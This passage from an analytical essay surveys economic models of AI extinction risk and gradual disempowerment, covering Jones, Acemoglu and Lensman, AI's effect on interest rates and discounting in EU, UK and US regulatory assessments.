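| Growth of 1.5% instead of 2% for 20 years, then 2% again | 14% | 15% |

In the first case, people pay for 20 years to prevent a permanent loss, so Stern's parameters justify acting on a much smaller risk. In the second, slower growth leaves consumption permanently about 9% lower. Stern's low discount rate gives great weight to both this cost and the harm prevented, so the two sets of parameters give almost the same answer. Someone who expects restrictions to leave society permanently poorer could accept all of Stern's ethical assumptions and still want to wait until the risk looked fairly high.

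## Economic models of AI risk and what they imply about waiting

Several economists have modelled dangerous AI and found good reasons for caution without giving any weight to future generations. Pure time preference (δ) has no effect on the result in one of the best-known models and little effect in another. But most of this work concerns a sudden catastrophe rather than a gradual loss of influence among people who survive.

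### Faster growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. He assumes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance of killing everyone. People choose when to stop using the AI, and if they survive, their consumption permanently stays at the level it has reached.

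By standard estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. If another year of AI carries that chance but adds 10% to consumption, it is worth the risk. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, and life becomes more valuable in dollars. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, and the consumption elasticity (η) determines how soon that happens.

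| η | Years of using the AI | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and people should not use the AI at all. Jones invented both risk figures for illustration.

δ has no effect on these results. The extra consumption and the possible loss both last for ever from the same moment, so discounting reduces them equally. The effect of η is the reverse of its usual effect in climate economics, where a high value favours slow emissions cuts. In Jones's model a high η makes extra wealth count for less compared with staying alive, which favours caution. With Stern's η of 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, but with Nordhaus's 2 they should accept only 4%.

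Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start, after which growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. If η is 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1%, because welfare from consumption has an upper limit when η is above 1. The results change if AI also helps people live longer. The table gives the highest acceptable risk when AI makes consumption infinite and η is 2.

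| δ minus the birth rate | Mortality stays at 1% a year | Mortality falls to 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91.2% |

Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but raises it to 91% if AI also halves mortality. This is partly because births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows and total welfare becomes enormous. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, Jones still finds that doubling life expectancy would justify a 50% risk. Anyone who doubts that longer lives and a larger population can make up for a high chance of extinction will reject both figures. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and acknowledges that many would disagree.

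These models leave out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds that option and allows the economy to grow without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

### Spending to prevent a catastrophe

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and estimates how much they should spend to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person.

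How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's central case, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

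The 15.8% figure counts only the welfare of people already alive. Adding a future population the size of the present one raises it to 29.5%. Jones uses a δ of about 1% a year, but other values would make little difference because the danger is so close. A benefit ten years away keeps 99% of its value at Stern's δ and 86% at Nordhaus's. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on the welfare of all future generations, because doing so would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

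The weakest part of Jones's estimate is how well spending reduces AI risk, which nobody has measured. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The results therefore support spending something much more strongly than they support any particular amount.

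Jones's method does not extend easily to a gradual loss of influence, because the value of a life does not measure what people lose if they survive. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly criticizes models that count only consumption, total welfare or survival.

### When slow adoption is best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, come closer to the problem of gradual loss. Their model can represent harms such as mass unemployment and disinformation that damages democracy, and some of the harm is permanent. It works as follows:

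1. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster.
2. There is a 20% chance that the new technology is dangerous. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average and costs between one and five times the output of each industry using it.
3. Half of the industries that have switched by then cannot switch back.
4. Each year without harm makes people more confident that the technology is safe. After 20 such years, the estimated chance that it is dangerous has fallen from 20% to about 8%.

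In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly, starting with the industries where it could do the least harm, and to speed up as confidence grows. They use a discount rate of 4%. All of it is pure time preference (δ), because in their model an extra dollar is worth the same however rich people are.

At that rate, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The more powerful technology should spread more slowly because the harm grows with its power. A permanent loss that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $71 if it grows at 2.6%, and $500 if it grows at 3.8%.

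The discount rate matters much more here than in Jones's models. At Nordhaus's 5.5%, the same two losses have present values of $34 and $59, and Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives full adoption after about 33 and 27 years, so the more powerful technology should spread *faster*. A high discount rate therefore favours quicker adoption, although full adoption should still take about three decades. At Stern's 1.4%, the losses grow faster than discounting reduces them, so their total is infinite and the model yields no result.

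The case for waiting rests partly on the model's other assumptions. The old and new technologies start out equally productive, so waiting gives up little output at first. People also learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early trials in a few industries might be better if people could learn only by using it.

The harm also appears on a definite date and everyone recognises it, so years without harm are reassuring. A gradual loss of people's influence might go unnoticed for a long time, so uneventful years would be much weaker evidence of safety. Governments would need to measure directly whether people could still change institutions' decisions.

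### Why slow adoption needs early regulation

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm they might cause. If a government waits to regulate, adoption will be fast, so the case for slow adoption is not a case for delaying regulation.

They propose a tax on using the technology, equal to the expected harm that a company ignores. The tax should be higher in industries that would find it harder to switch back. With the numbers in their example, the tax on any one industry is highest at the start and then falls, because confidence grows faster than the potential harm. Nordhaus's climate-policy ramp instead starts with a low carbon tax that rises over time.

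A single tax rate for all industries may not work, because the companies that could harm society most are not always the ones that would suffer most from it. For example, disinformation might damage democracy while earning money for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments could ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough, and let other industries choose freely whether to use it.

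The Toronto economist Joshua Gans finds that in many situations, making companies liable for harm after it happens works better than restricting technology in advance. Liability avoids banning technology that turns out to be safe. But courts must be able to identify who caused the harm and make them pay, and payment may not restore lost influence.

*Radical Optionality* recommends that governments worried about acting too early or too late build the capacity to regulate AI now, even if they don't yet know which uses to restrict. That would make a later decision more useful.

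### AI and market interest rates

Nordhaus matched his discount rate to market returns, but AI could change those returns for reasons that have little to do with how much people should protect the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, show that expecting either very fast growth or extinction should raise interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return.

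In the Ramsey equation, if η is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 30% a year, the interest rate rises by 28 percentage points. A 5% yearly risk of extinction adds about 5 points, because it works like a higher δ. Chow and colleagues used inflation-protected bonds and surveys of inflation forecasts in 89 countries and found that higher growth expectations go with higher long-term rates. In an earlier online post, they noted that 30- to 50-year rates were low and concluded that either advanced AI was far off or investors were badly underestimating it.

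This makes market rates a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. If fear of extinction raises the safe interest rate from 2% to 7%, an analyst who adopts the new rate will value a $1,000 loss in 20 years at $258 instead of $673, even though people think the danger has grown. The analyst also cannot tell from the rate alone whether investors expect great wealth or disaster.

Recent evidence makes interest rates even harder to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

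In a standard model with an η of 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction by about 0.1 percentage points. But Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations that they cannot rule out with their data. The gains from AI might go to wealthy people who save much of their income, or AI might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

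AI could also make the economy grow faster while leaving buyers of safe bonds worse off. In a model by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. A low rate therefore doesn't prove that investors expect little change from AI.

Ordinary investment also affects interest rates. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that spending on data centres pushes rates up, although lower housing investment has offset this for now. If a government raised its discount rate in response, it would give less weight to future harm partly because technology companies were borrowing more.

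### Short-sighted institutions and divided victims

Governments can neglect the future without applying a high discount rate. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments concentrate on visible crises even when they know that preventing less visible problems would do more good. AI systems that select information to attract attention make this worse. Staff and money move from prevention to emergencies, until institutions lack the expertise to question AI decisions. By then, the systems may also have entrenched values that people no longer hold.

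In Sahoo's simulation, people's ability to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as procedures for challenging AI decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. Sahoo chose the equations to represent the argument, so these dates are not forecasts based on how real governments have behaved. Sahoo's proposed remedies include protected budgets for prevention and requirements that people deliberate on important decisions themselves. If Sahoo is right, lowering the official discount rate would achieve little, because officials already know that prevention is worthwhile and still put crises first.

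An earlier model does include discounting, but it concerns the impatience of people whom AI might harm, not the advice of economists. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, divide those people into current victims, such as artists who have lost work, and future victims, whose jobs are still safe. Future victims can pay a cost now to support the current ones. This makes it more likely that they will jointly win restrictions on AI, which would benefit them every year afterwards. They should help if

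(yearly benefit × increase in the chance of winning) ÷ (e^r − 1) > cost

where r is their personal discount rate. Suppose helping costs $1,000, winning is worth $500 a year, and helping raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit is about $3,550 at a discount rate of 1.4% but only $880 at 5.5%, so the more impatient person waits. People may also wait because they underestimate the harm, expect to gain from AI, or think the outcome is already certain.

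Park and Tegmark assume that the groups unite only if everyone agrees, so each person's decision can determine whether they do. In a real campaign, one more supporter seldom changes the result, and even very patient people may leave the work to others. Their historical examples, such as an anti-litter campaign founded by packaging companies, show how industries can divide their opponents, but not that impatience caused the division.

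### Whether official assessments discount harm from AI

Discounting could delay AI rules the way it supposedly delayed climate policy only if officials estimated long-run harm and then reduced it with a high discount rate. American regulators could do this for climate rules because they had a price for each ton of carbon dioxide, but governments have no comparable price for lost human influence.

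The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, shows that regulation can go ahead without an estimate of long-run harm to discount. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. It described the benefits for safety and fundamental rights but did not add them up in money.

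In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. Its reasons were different: technical standards were not ready, and it wanted to reduce the burden on companies.

In Britain, the period covered by an assessment of new regulations, normally ten years, can matter more than the discount rate. At the Treasury's 3.5% discount rate, a loss in the tenth year is counted at 71% of its value, but a loss in the eleventh is usually not counted at all. A ten-year assessment would miss most of a permanent loss of influence even if the discount rate were zero. In 2023 the government decided to rely on existing regulators instead of passing a general AI law, mainly because it feared that early legislation would hold back innovation.

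American presidents have set much of federal AI policy through executive orders, which do not require the cost-benefit analysis that major regulations do. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later he issued an order making American dominance in AI the official goal. Competition with other countries explains this change in policy better than any calculation about future harm.

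Impatience may still have influenced these governments informally, since a minister can dismiss a distant danger without calculating its present value. But blaming economists' discount rates would require finding an assessment that put a monetary value on long-run harm from AI and whose conclusion depended on the rate. Britain and the European Union would be better places to look than the United States, because they have published assessments of their general approach to regulating AI.
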